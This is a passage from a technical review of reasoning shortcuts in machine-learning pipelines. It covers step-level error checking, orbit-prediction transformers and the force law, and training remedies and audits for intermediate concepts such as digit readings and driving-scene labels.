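One of their examples also raises a doubt about what the raters were counting. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model computed 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and computed 6 × 2 = 12. Since the multiplication is right, the model may well have used the correct fact and described it badly. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, so the error rates in the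 table measure only errors in what the model wrote.

### Finding the first wrong step

A proof has no final number to compare with a key, so a grader has to read the steps. Several benchmarks now test whether automatic checkers can do this. In ProcessBench, the checker has to find the earliest error in a mathematical solution, as marked by experts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe this as still difficult even for strong checkers.

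They blame the usual procedure, in which a checker reads forward and stops at the first step it rejects. For example, a solution might assume in its second step, without justification, that a number is even, and not reach an impossible result until the fifth. A checker that misses the assumption will report the fifth step as the first error.

Wang and colleagues' method checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports the step after it. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the method breaks that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. A final stage compares the candidates for the original mistake. Wang and colleagues report that the method is more accurate than existing checkers on several kinds of reasoning task.

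They also prove that the two-way check raises an alarm no later than the forward check. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the two-way check flags everything the forward check flags and some other steps. An earlier alarm isn't always more accurate. If a step follows from what came before but doesn't support the next step, the mistake may be in the next step, which is why the method needs its final stage.

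Finding a wrong step doesn't establish whether the answer depended on it. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by editing the solution. The tester changes the conclusion of one step, leaves the other steps unchanged, and records in advance which way the answer should move. A model then reads the edited solution and gives an answer. If the answer doesn't move, the test gives the step little credit for producing it.

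In the face-mask problem, a tester could change the first result from 6 masks a day to 8, which should raise the answer from 12 to 16. But the second step still contains 6 × 2 = 12, and a model could copy the 12. The answer would then stay the same even if the model had needed the first step when it wrote the solution. The test is more informative for steps whose results don't reappear later. Shukla and colleagues treat the edits as evidence, but not proof, of dependence, and their paper proposes a framework and a plan to test it on two collections of mathematics problems. Researchers can also make similar changes to a network's internal states, so that the test doesn't rely on its written text.

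### Predicting orbits without the force law

A network that only predicts the next item in a sequence has no named intermediate values, and researchers have to choose what to look for in it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a case with a well-known answer. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet, proportional to

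m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The same law applies to many problems that ellipses don't cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits acquires anything like it.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, was trained on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, simulated using Newton's laws, to predict the next position. On solar systems absent from its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

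Next they tested whether the trained network could learn to predict force from few examples. It should do so easily if its earlier predictions relied on masses, distances and velocities, because force is a simple function of them. They trained it further on the planets of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the recorded moments. Its force predictions for the other moments were poor.

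A larger version with 10,000 simulated systems used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find which force law the network's predictions followed. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance.

Vafa and colleagues ran a control to check whether the failure had a simpler cause, such as too few examples. They gave the same examples, along with the true masses, positions and velocities, to a very simple learning method. The formula search then recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the examples were sufficient for a learner with the right intermediate quantities.

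Another possible problem is that a network can't infer a planet's own mass from positions, because the mass hardly affects the planet's orbit. The experimenters allowed for this by supplying two true forces from every test system. The masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance. The experimenters also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

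Vafa's team tried a small version of the force task on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, with no hint that those 10 values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The study covers only models from 2025 or earlier. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking whether models had so far made the step from prediction to understanding, not whether they could.

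The same paper contains a closer parallel to reasoning shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of Othello, a board game, and the transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then trained networks further to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but many allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Several boards can share one set of legal moves, just as several digit pairs can share one sum, and predicting legal moves does not require a network to distinguish those boards.

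The networks had still learned a lot about the board, though not its complete state. On a new task, saying which colour had more pieces, the transformer trained on Othello games reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same network without that training.

### Does good prediction need the force law?

In the orbit network's defense, it was trained to predict positions and does so almost perfectly, and Kepler also predicted planetary positions without a force law. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a similar argument about public money. Society funds science for its predictions and their benefits, the argument goes, and would probably accept them without the understanding. The essay cites the orbit study as a reason not to accept this argument too quickly.

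Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, provide evidence for part of the reply. They trained new transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then tested how well a simple linear formula could read various quantities from the network's internal state:

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
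| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A network given a long history of positions represents the ellipse very precisely, while one given only two positions represents the force. The long-history network also predicts future positions more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between these networks by held-out prediction error would pick the long-history network, which represents force less precisely but would be the right choice for predicting orbits.

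The reply therefore refutes the claim that the missing force law is a fault in the predictions. It also shows that an unexpected intermediate state can be sound, since an ellipse correctly describes an orbit.

It doesn't help a pipeline whose concepts have names. Nobody labelled any part of the orbit network "force", so no user was misled about what any part meant. The driving model's "red light" output has a stated meaning, so it is wrong when it responds to pedestrians, even if the car stops when it should.

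The reply also doesn't cover new tasks. An ellipse can't describe the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine, or of a planet pulled off course by a large neighbour, but the force law applies to both. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would do better on such unfamiliar cases.

Their results also don't show how the original orbit network made its predictions. They found only a rough map of positions in its input layer, with an R² of about 0.86. Their own networks received exact coordinates, and all the simulated planets orbited a star of the same mass, which makes the force much easier to represent. Even when a formula can recover a quantity from a network's internal state, the network may not use that quantity to make its predictions.

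## Training methods that constrain the intermediate concepts

Training longer on the same labels can't remove a reasoning shortcut, because the shortcut already fits those labels. Developers have to change the problem so that fewer relabellings fit. They can supply more information, change the output function, restrict the extractor or add a term to the training loss.

In their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues express such remedies as extra conditions on the relabelling α. The labels alone require β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support. Other requirements come on top:

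- Labelling concept i in some examples requires αᵢ(g) = gᵢ in those examples.
- A second task with output function β′ requires β′(α(g)) = β′(g) as well.
- Reconstructing the input requires α(g) ≠ α(g′) whenever g ≠ g′.

The conditions are easy to compare on XOR. The table counts the relabellings that survive, including the intended one, when all four combinations of bits occur:

| Added to the XOR labels | Extractor sees the whole input | Shared extractor |
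|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 |
| Both bits labelled whenever they are (0, 0) | 8 | 1 |
| First bit labelled in every example | 1 | 1 |
| AND of the same bits as a second task | 4 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of the input | 4 | 2 |

A count of 1 means that no shortcut gives perfect training scores. Training may still fail to reach the intended solution, as it did in several of the experiments below.

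### Labels for some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to annotate concepts in some examples and add the extractor's errors on them to the loss. For XOR, labelling the first bit everywhere also fixes the second, because the XOR label then determines it. Under the traffic rule, labelling one concept doesn't fix the other. If annotators mark "red light" correctly in every scene but never mark pedestrians, the label "stop" forces the extractor to report a pedestrian only when there is no red light. At a red light the label is "stop" either way, so it doesn't constrain the "pedestrian" output. Four of the 27 relabellings survive, and two of them miss every pedestrian at a red light. With either of those two, the ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency would still drive on when a pedestrian is crossing.

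Training on complete annotations can produce the same mistake. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) shows two BDD-OIA frames with pedestrians crossing the road. Annotators marked the pedestrians in one frame but not in the other, where a red light was already a reason to stop. An extractor that fits these annotations perfectly would have 100% concept accuracy against them, but it would have learned "pedestrian who is the reason for stopping" instead of "pedestrian".

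In theory, labelling just the 4s and 9s in MNIST-EvenOdd removes all 35 shortcuts, because correct readings of those two digits fix the offsets of all the even and all the odd digits. But when Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and 9 in the training data, they measured digit accuracies of 1% for DeepProbLog, 26% for Logic Tensor Networks and 30% for Semantic Loss. If the eight sums are equally common, 4s and 9s make up a quarter of the digits, so Logic Tensor Networks seems to have learned the two labelled digits and almost nothing else. DeepProbLog misclassified even those two. Its label accuracy was only 75%, so it had converged to a suboptimal solution.

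### A retinal pipeline with a supervised first stage

An early medical system avoided the problem by labelling the whole intermediate stage. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, built a pipeline for three-dimensional eye scans. The first network learned from 877 hand-segmented scans to assign each point of a scan to one of 15 classes, such as a tissue layer or a pocket of fluid. The second network took only the resulting tissue map and predicted the diagnosis and how urgently the patient needed a specialist. It learned from 14,884 scans with known outcomes.

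The developers trained the two networks separately, so errors in the diagnosis never changed the tissue map. The referral decision was wrong for 5.5% of 997 test patients, but the error rate was 46.6% on scans from a different make of scanner. The developers then retrained only the segmentation network, with 152 more hand-segmented scans, and the error rate fell to 3.4% on 116 patients. They could leave the diagnosis network unchanged because the new maps used the same tissue classes. Shortcuts prevent this kind of reuse, which here depended on experts who could draw the concepts by hand.

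### Concept labels from vision-language models

When no experts are available, developers can use a vision-language model, a network trained on images with text, to label which concepts appear in each image. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models trained on these labels, using three datasets that also have expert concept labels: computer-generated objects (Shapes3d), celebrity faces (CelebA) and bird photographs (CUB). All models on a dataset used the experts' list of concepts, so differences in vocabulary couldn't affect the comparison.

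The quality of the automatic labels varied widely. On the birds, 97% of the concepts Grounding DINO reported were present (its precision), and it found 90% of those present (its recall). On the faces, the best annotator, LLaVA, had a precision of 69% and a recall of 67%. On the generated objects, where the concepts are simple colours and shapes, the best was CLIP, with 32% and 30%. Debole and colleagues suspect that the scores were low there because the artificial images are too unlike the models' training data.

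Each cell below gives the label F1 and then the concept score, which the paper calls AUC:

| Source of concept labels | Objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

On the faces, where the label was the person's gender, all three automatic sources matched or beat the experts on labels but had much worse concepts. On the birds, CLIP scored eight points higher than Grounding DINO on labels but less than a third as high on concepts, so choosing between them by label score would have meant choosing the worse concepts.

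The concept scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Random guessing gives an ordinary AUC of 0.5, so a score of 0.17 would mean the extractor ranks images in nearly reverse order. The paper may have computed a different area, such as the one under a precision-recall curve, for which random guessing gives a much lower score. The ranking of the sources doesn't depend on which area it used.

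Leakage explains part of the gap between labels and concepts. To measure it, Debole and colleagues trained one classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the label and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. They repeated the comparison as they added concepts and averaged the scores' advantage, scaled to a maximum of 1. On the faces, leakage was 0.41 with expert labels, 0.92 with Grounding DINO and 0.99 with LLaVA. Even with all the concepts, every model's scores predicted gender better than the true concepts did.

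The annotating models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of their cost. Newer models may well label concepts more accurately, but a developer would still need some human labels to check this on a particular dataset.

### A second task on the same concepts

Developers can also have the same extractor serve two output functions. A relabelling then survives only if it preserves both labels. Take the parity of a digit sum, which leaves a shared extractor 19,531,250 relabellings when all pairs of digits occur. Now add the product of the two digits as a second label. For a pair of equal digits, the extractor's reading must satisfy

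α(a) · α(a) = a · a, and so α(a) = a.

This holds for every digit, so only the intended relabelling survives.

Labelling one digit constrains the extractor much less than the product does. If annotators label the 3s, the extractor can no longer read odd digits as even, which removes half of the relabellings. Requiring α(3) = 3 removes four-fifths of the rest, leaving 5⁹ = 1,953,125. Each of the other nine digits can still be read as any digit of its own parity, so matching the product requires labels for all ten digits. If some other method forces the extractor to keep the digits distinct, labels for four even and four odd digits are enough.

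Training on two tasks together can rule out shortcuts that each task allows on its own. When the data contain only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), just one wrong reading of the digits fits all the sums. It reads both 0 and 2 as 1, so it gives their product as 1 instead of 0. Every wrong reading that fits the products changes at least one sum, so only the correct reading fits both sets of labels.

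The second rule must distinguish combinations of concepts that the first rule gives the same label. Suppose the driving model also learns from an ambulance that ignores red lights and stops only for pedestrians. The "pedestrian" output must then always be right, but the "red light" output can take either value when there is a pedestrian, so four relabellings still fit both sets of labels. The second task also needs its own labels. An annotator has to read both digits to record their product, so the method saves effort mainly when the second label exists for some other reason.

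### Writing the rule as a matrix

Other researchers keep the rule and change how it enters training. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, store a logic program as a matrix of zeros and ones. Each row is a rule, and the columns are the statements it may depend on, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", together with their negations. The extractor supplies a truth value between 0 and 1 for each statement. If a rule has n conditions with truth values w₁ to wₙ, its conditions hold to the degree

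max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)).

Two conditions with truth values of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to give 0.7, but two at 0.5 give 0. When a constraint is broken, a special statement becomes true, which the loss penalises. Takemura and Inoue argue that this design pushes the network towards definite concept values, whereas softer versions of logic let it satisfy a constraint with partial truths.

They tested the method on MNIST-Half, whose four training sums allow two shortcuts, and then added more pairs. NeurASP, an older system, computes its training signal with a logic solver. The table gives digit accuracy:

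| Pairs added to training | DeepProbLog | NeurASP | Matrix method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 0 + 2 | 0.2% | 97.4% | 68.3% |
| 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 0.2% | 91.7% | 80.1% |
| 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 0.2% | 99.4% | 81.8% |
| All three | 0.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The digits 0 and 1 make up 41.2% of the MNIST test images of 0 to 4, so the matrix method probably classified those two correctly in the original task and misclassified 2, 3 and 4, as both shortcuts do. The additional data improved the concepts. The extractor must already classify 0 correctly, so the pair 0 + 2 forces it to classify 2 correctly as well, which in turn determines 3 and 4. No shortcut therefore fits the data from the second row on. NeurASP nearly reached this solution at once, while the matrix method needed two more pairs.

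No shortcuts exist in the lower rows, so they can't explain DeepProbLog's results there. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, and the same system learned digits almost perfectly in other addition experiments. A fault in the set-up seems more likely, and it weakens the comparison.

The paper's printed constraint for the sum 5 accepts only a 2 followed by a 3. Taken literally, this makes the sum label a concept label, because it fixes both digits, and neither shortcut would satisfy it. But the paper counts three valid mappings for the original task, so the experiments may have used a looser constraint.

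Takemura and Inoue also removed all labels for the digit 6 and supplied the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6". A network can satisfy this rule without learning to recognise 6s, by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The network trained with Semantic Loss did so, classifying no rotated 6 as a 9 and recognising no 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the 6s, and DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, recognised 97.7%.

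### Separate processing of input parts

Giving the extractor one part of the input at a time removes every shortcut for digit sums when all digit pairs are present, but it does not remove renamings such as the XOR flip. It also requires a way to split inputs that are not already separated like the two digit images, such as a street scene.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured the effect of separation on Kand-Logic, the task with patterns of coloured shapes. An object detector cut out each shape, and the extractor classified each one separately. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog scored 50% on labels and 35% on concepts. Since the label is yes or no and each concept has three values, guessing would give about the same scores. DeepProbLog failed to learn the task, so this result can't count as a reasoning shortcut.

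Using separate networks for shape and colour became useful once the extractor was pretrained on some labelled shapes. With this pretraining, a single network for both reached 58% accuracy on concepts but still only 51% on labels, while separate networks reached 92% on concepts and 81% on labels.

### Extra terms in the loss

Loss terms that need no annotation are attractive because they add only computing time. One of these, *reconstruction*, trains a second network, the decoder, to reproduce the input from the concepts. If the extractor reads both 2 and 4 as 3, the decoder lacks the information to reproduce the right digit. But the decoder also needs information about style, such as slant and stroke width, and if the channel that carries style can also carry the digit's identity, the loss doesn't penalize merging digits. Reconstruction can at best make the relabelling one-to-one. In MNIST-EvenOdd,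 that still leaves one shortcut, which swaps each even digit with an odd one and so gets every digit wrong.

An *entropy* term rewards the extractor for using all the concept values. Let p̄(c) be the average probability that it gives to the value c over a batch of images. The term raises

H = −Σ p̄(c) · ln p̄(c).

For ten digits, H reaches its maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 only when the extractor uses all ten equally often. An extractor that uses only three can't exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The term discourages merging digits, but it doesn't distinguish a correct reading from a renaming. It can also do harm where concepts are naturally rare. For example, it would reward a driving model for predicting pedestrians on half of all streets.

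*Contrastive learning* trains the extractor to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of one image and different descriptions to different images. Images that look alike then form clusters, which makes it harder for the extractor to merge digits of different shapes. The clusters have no names, so the method doesn't rule out any renaming of the digits. The self-supervised pre-training that Topan, Rolnick and Si used to overcome SATNet's failure similarly starts by learning from unlabelled images.

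*Smoothing* has a different aim, which is to stop the extractor from committing itself when the labels leave a choice. In a "stop" scene it would ideally give a third of the probability to each of the three concept vectors that fit. No shortcut disappears, but the model's probabilities then express the ambiguity, as an ensemble of different extractors also can. DeepProbLog can't represent this answer. It predicts each concept independently, so "stop" has probability 1 only if

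(1 − p_red) · (1 − p_ped) = 0,

which forces it to be certain of a red light or of a pedestrian.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several of these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. Each cell gives label accuracy and then digit accuracy, in per cent:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 8 | 99 / 8 | 61 / 13 |
| Reconstruction | 75 / 17 | 99 / 1 | 72 / 14 |
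| Entropy | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 77 / 55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 75 / 1 | 99 / 30 | 77 / 26 |
| Entropy and labels for 4 and 9 | 96 / 97 | 99 / 38 | 97 / 98 |
| All of the above | 95 / 98 | 99 / 40 | 91 / 95 |
| Pre-training on ten labelled images | 95 / 64 | 98 / 52 | 89 / 51 |
| The same, repeated before each pass through the data | 95 / 84 | 98 / 95 | 78 / 27 |
| Prototypes | 98 / 97 | 97 / 98 | 91 / 95 |

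With reconstruction alone, all three systems still used only three of the ten digits, although in theory a model that reconstructs its input perfectly can't merge digits. Entropy alone raised DeepProbLog's label accuracy to 99%, but only 1% of its digits were right. Adding labels for 4 and 9 raised digit accuracy to 97%. The two remedies plausibly complement each other, since entropy discourages merging and getting either 4 or 9 right rules out the one shortcut that doesn't merge digits.

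The results for Semantic Loss show that label accuracy can reveal little about whether a remedy improves the intermediate concepts. Label accuracy stays between 97% and 99% in all nine rows, while digit accuracy ranges from 1% to 98%. The method predicts the sum with an extra network, so it can get the label right even when it gets the digits wrong. The prototype version has the highest digit accuracy and the lowest label accuracy of the nine.

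### Prototypes

The last row of the table comes from the method that Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose. It needs as little as one labelled image for each concept value, and works as follows:

1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*.
2. The *prototype* of a concept value is the average embedding of its labelled images.
3. For a new image, the method measures the squared distance d² from its embedding to each prototype. The probability of a value is proportional to e^(−d²).
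4. The rule combines these probabilities into a label, and training reduces the label error while keeping the labelled images near their own prototypes.

If 3 and 5 are the only possible digits, and an image's embedding has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 3 and of 3 from the prototype for 5, the model gives the image a probability of 0.88 of being a 3. When the label allows several readings, training moves the embedding most strongly towards prototypes that are already close. An ordinary output layer that turns scores into probabilities has a gradient of the same form, with its own weights in place of the prototypes, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia present this behaviour as the key difference from ordinary networks. The more important difference is that labelled images determine the prototypes, while training can move an ordinary layer's weights anywhere.

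They also prove that if all images of a given digit lie closest to the same prototype, a relabelling is possible only if it is correct on every labelled value and preserves the task's labels. With one labelled image per digit, only the identity remains. This result depends mainly on the assumption about distances, which lets a single image stand for its whole class. Training is not guaranteed to produce such clusters, but digit accuracies of 95% to 98% suggest that it nearly did.

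An ordinary extractor pre-trained on the same ten labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached digit accuracies of only 51% to 64%. The prototypes lose much of their advantage when some concept values have no labelled example. The method then places each missing prototype at random near the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 with every value labelled to 0.65 with one value unlabelled and 0.42 with two.

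With all concept values labelled, DeepProbLog with prototypes reached 94% accuracy on concepts and 99% on labels in Kand-Logic. Each example has nine shapes with two concept values each, or 18 in total. If the 6% of errors were scattered at random, only about a third of the examples would have no concept errors. The 99% label accuracy is hard to explain unless the rule masks most of the remaining errors.

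The driving results are much weaker. For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts:

| DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA | Action accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Concept collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76% | 64% | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Labelled images used during training | 74% | 83% | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Prototypes | 63% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Prototypes doubled the concept F1, but only to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. They also lowered action accuracy by 13 points, which the paper's main text doesn't report. The clearest improvement is reduced collapse, since the extractor now uses most of the possible values. As the second row shows, accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts because an extractor can reach 83% by predicting "absent" nearly every time.

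Another of their experiments on the same data suggests that a few labelled images lose influence as training data without concept labels is added. An ordinary DeepProbLog model kept its labelled images throughout, but its concepts got worse as it received more of this data. The quality of the prototype version's concepts stayed about the same.

### Prototypes without a task-specific loss

The prototype method still needs a differentiable loss that expresses the rule for each new task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (September 2026) replaces this loss with a list of concept vectors and their labels, which a program generates before training. For each training example, the method selects several vectors with the example's label, scores them with the prototypes, and trains the extractor towards the best-scoring ones.

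For an image pair with the label 10, the candidates might be (4, 6) and (1, 9). The prototypes assign the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.5 of being a 6 and 0.2 of being a 9. The candidates' scores are the products, 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.94 and 0.06, so the training target for the first image is "4" with weight 0.94 and "1" with weight 0.06. A random search step regularly replaces candidates with others that fit the same label.

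The method builds on soft grounding, a form of smoothing by Li and colleagues (2023) that spreads probability over the solutions but has no labelled images to guide it. The table compares them. Each cell gives label accuracy and then concept accuracy, in per cent:

| Task | Soft grounding | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Prototypes with a list of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, unseen pairs | 5 / 27 | 74 / 85 | 93 / 96 |
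| 4 × 4 Sudoku, valid or not | 76 / 32 | 91 / 99 | 90 / 99 |
| Kand-Logic | not tested | 84 / 91 | 82 / 90 |

On Sudoku, soft grounding classified three-quarters of the boards correctly but identified the four digits with accuracy little better than chance. This gap is to be expected, because consistently renaming the digits does not change whether a board is valid.

The results differ on the digit task because the test pairs mix even and odd digits, which the training pairs never did. The label is right roughly when both digits are, so label accuracy is close to the square of digit accuracy. The unrounded digit accuracies of 85.4% and 96.4% give 0.854² ≈ 0.73 and 0.964² ≈ 0.93, close to the reported label scores. Soft grounding's label accuracy of 5% is a clear failure, though the paper describes it as non-trivial. The method had learned the wrong digits, and the new combinations exposed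 this.

The test pairs may also partly explain why Semantic Loss with prototypes does worse here than in the 2025 paper, which reported 97% on labels and 98% on digits. The 2025 scores seem to come from familiar pairs, since DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels but only 1% of the digits right in that paper. Unfamiliar pairs can't explain the lower digit accuracy, though, if the extractor reads each image separately. The new paper reports a standard deviation of 17 points and attributes it to runs that collapsed into shortcuts, so one labelled image per digit doesn't prevent shortcuts in every run.

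The paper also reports results on the Sudoku task with parts of the method removed one at a time. Label accuracy fell to 60% without the prototypes in the scoring and to 51% with a single candidate per example. The single candidate did more harm, although the discussion describes the missing prototypes as the most damaging change. Digit accuracy without prototype scoring was still 90%. Since 24 renamings of the four digits preserve every valid board, no method could name the digits that well from board labels alone. The labelled images must still have influenced training, most likely through the part of the loss that groups images around their prototypes.

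The main practical gain is speed. A pass through the Sudoku data took 21.5 seconds instead of 43.4, and one through the digit data took 60.2 instead of 70.2. However, someone has to generate a list of solutions for every new rule. For Kand-Logic, a complete list would be too long, so the method used a sample. If the sample leaves out an example's true concepts, it can only train the extractor towards wrong ones.

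## Checking the concepts of a trained pipeline

The searches for shortcuts described earlier cover every relabelling that training might produce. Once a pipeline has been trained, a developer can test the one extractor that training did produce. The most direct test compares the extractor's concepts with the true ones on a sample of images. If true concepts are unavailable, the remaining tests rely on other labels, other models or the network's internal state, and are less conclusive.

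### A random audit sample

If a person labels one concept in each of 59 randomly drawn images and the extractor agrees every time, the auditor can be 95% confident that the concept error is below 5%. The arithmetic is the same as for a perfect label score, since an extractor with a 5% error rate would agree on all 59 images with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. With 58 images that probability is 0.051, so 59 is the smallest sample that gives this confidence.

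An audit that allows one error needs 93 images for the same conclusion. One error among 59 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 5% to about 7.8%. The auditor must choose the sample size in advance, because anyone who keeps adding images until the result looks good will pass bad extractors more than 5% of the time.

Detecting a systematic renaming takes a much smaller sample. If an XOR extractor flips every bit, the first labelled image reveals the error. The other 58 images help bound the rate of scattered mistakes.

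The arithmetic assumes independent images and correct human labels. Twenty-one concepts from one dashcam frame share the same light and camera angle, so they provide much less evidence than 21 separate scenes. If 2% of the human labels are wrong, even a perfect extractor has only a 30% chance of agreeing with all 59, so auditors should recheck each disagreement before counting it as an error.

### Sampling by class

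A purely random sample can miss the concept that matters most. Suppose pedestrians appear in 2% of scenes and the "pedestrian" output never switches on. A sample of 59 scenes contains no pedestrian with probability 0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30, and in that case the output passes the audit. The conclusion would be true, since the output is wrong in only 2% of scenes, but it would be useless for pedestrian safety because the output misses every pedestrian.

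This can be fixed by drawing a separate sample for each true value, 59 scenes with a pedestrian and 59 without. If 2% of scenes have a pedestrian, finding 59 of them takes about 2,950 random scenes. Searching only the scenes labeled "stop" is faster and misses no pedestrians, because every scene with a pedestrian has that label. The search shouldn't be limited to scenes where the extractor reports a pedestrian, because that would exclude the pedestrians it misses.

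Checking 59 images for each of ten digits takes 590 images. But if the error rate on every digit were exactly 5%, at least one digit would pass by luck about 40% of the time. Keeping that risk below 5% for the whole audit takes 104 images per digit, or 1,040 in total.

If the extractor takes the whole scene as input, the sample also has to cover combinations of concepts. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, which take 236 scenes at 59 each. Twenty-one have about two million, so the auditor has to choose which combinations to sample. Those that share a label deserve priority, because confusing one with another doesn't change the label and so the label check can't detect it.

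### Confusion matrices and collapse

A confusion matrix distinguishes kinds of error that concept accuracy alone does not, because it shows which values the extractor outputs for each true value. If each row has a single large entry and no two of these entries share a column, the extractor has renamed the values, and the developer can fix this by renaming the outputs. If the large entries of two rows share a column, the extractor has merged two values, and renaming can't separate them. Small entries spread over many columns are ordinary mistakes.

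For an extractor that sees the whole input, a separate matrix for each concept can mislead. Take a driving model that exchanges red lights and pedestrians, and test it on 25 scenes of each kind. Its "red light" output is on in 25 of the 50 scenes with a red light and in 25 of the 50 without, exactly what a coin toss would give on average. A matrix of whole concept vectors, written as (red, pedestrian), shows the pattern:

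| True scene | Read as (0, 0) | Read as (1, 0) | Read as (0, 1) | Read as (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Concept collapse is the share of possible values that the extractor never outputs. Measuring it requires no concept labels, only knowledge of which values occur in the data. An extractor that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 has a collapse of 0.8. The measure counts a value as used even if it appears only once in 10,000 images, so it helps to also compute e^H, the effective number of values in use, where H is the entropy of the outputs over the whole sample. In the digit example, e^H is about 2. Neither measure can detect when an extractor has renamed the values. For example, an extractor that flips both bits of an XOR has a collapse of 0.

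### Changing the output function

An auditor without concept labels can keep the extractor fixed, replace the output function β with another function β′, and score the new labels. As with training on two tasks, a relabelling passes only if it preserves the labels from both β and β′, which together act as one finer label. The earlier counting formula therefore still applies to an extractor that sees the whole input, with M now the number of concept vectors that share both labels.

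A pipeline trained on the parity of a digit sum can be checked by testing it on the sum itself. With a shared extractor, 19,531,250 relabellings of the digits give the correct parity for every sum. Only the identity also gives the correct sums, provided the test includes pairs of equal digits.

Without such pairs, the test can pass an extractor that misreads every digit. Suppose every test pair has one even and one odd digit, and the extractor exchanges 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. It reads the even digit one too high and the odd digit one too low, so every sum is still correct. No other shortcut gets all the sums right on those pairs.

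If the extractor sees both images together, the sum leaves 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ relabellings, all of which also preserve parity. The table shows four faulty extractors, with all 100 pairs equally common:

| What the extractor does | Parity score | Sum score | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1 | 100% | 4% | 20% |
| Exchanges 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on | 100% | 50% | 0% |
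| Exchanges the two positions | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Replaces pairs by wrong pairs with the same sum wherever possible | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Checking the sum detects the first two, which a shared extractor can produce, but not the last two, which require an extractor that sees both images.

The ambulance rule of Marconato and colleagues can serve as the new function for the driving model. During an emergency run, the label is "stop" exactly when c_ped = 1. Replaying recorded scenes under this rule tests the extractor without putting anyone at risk.

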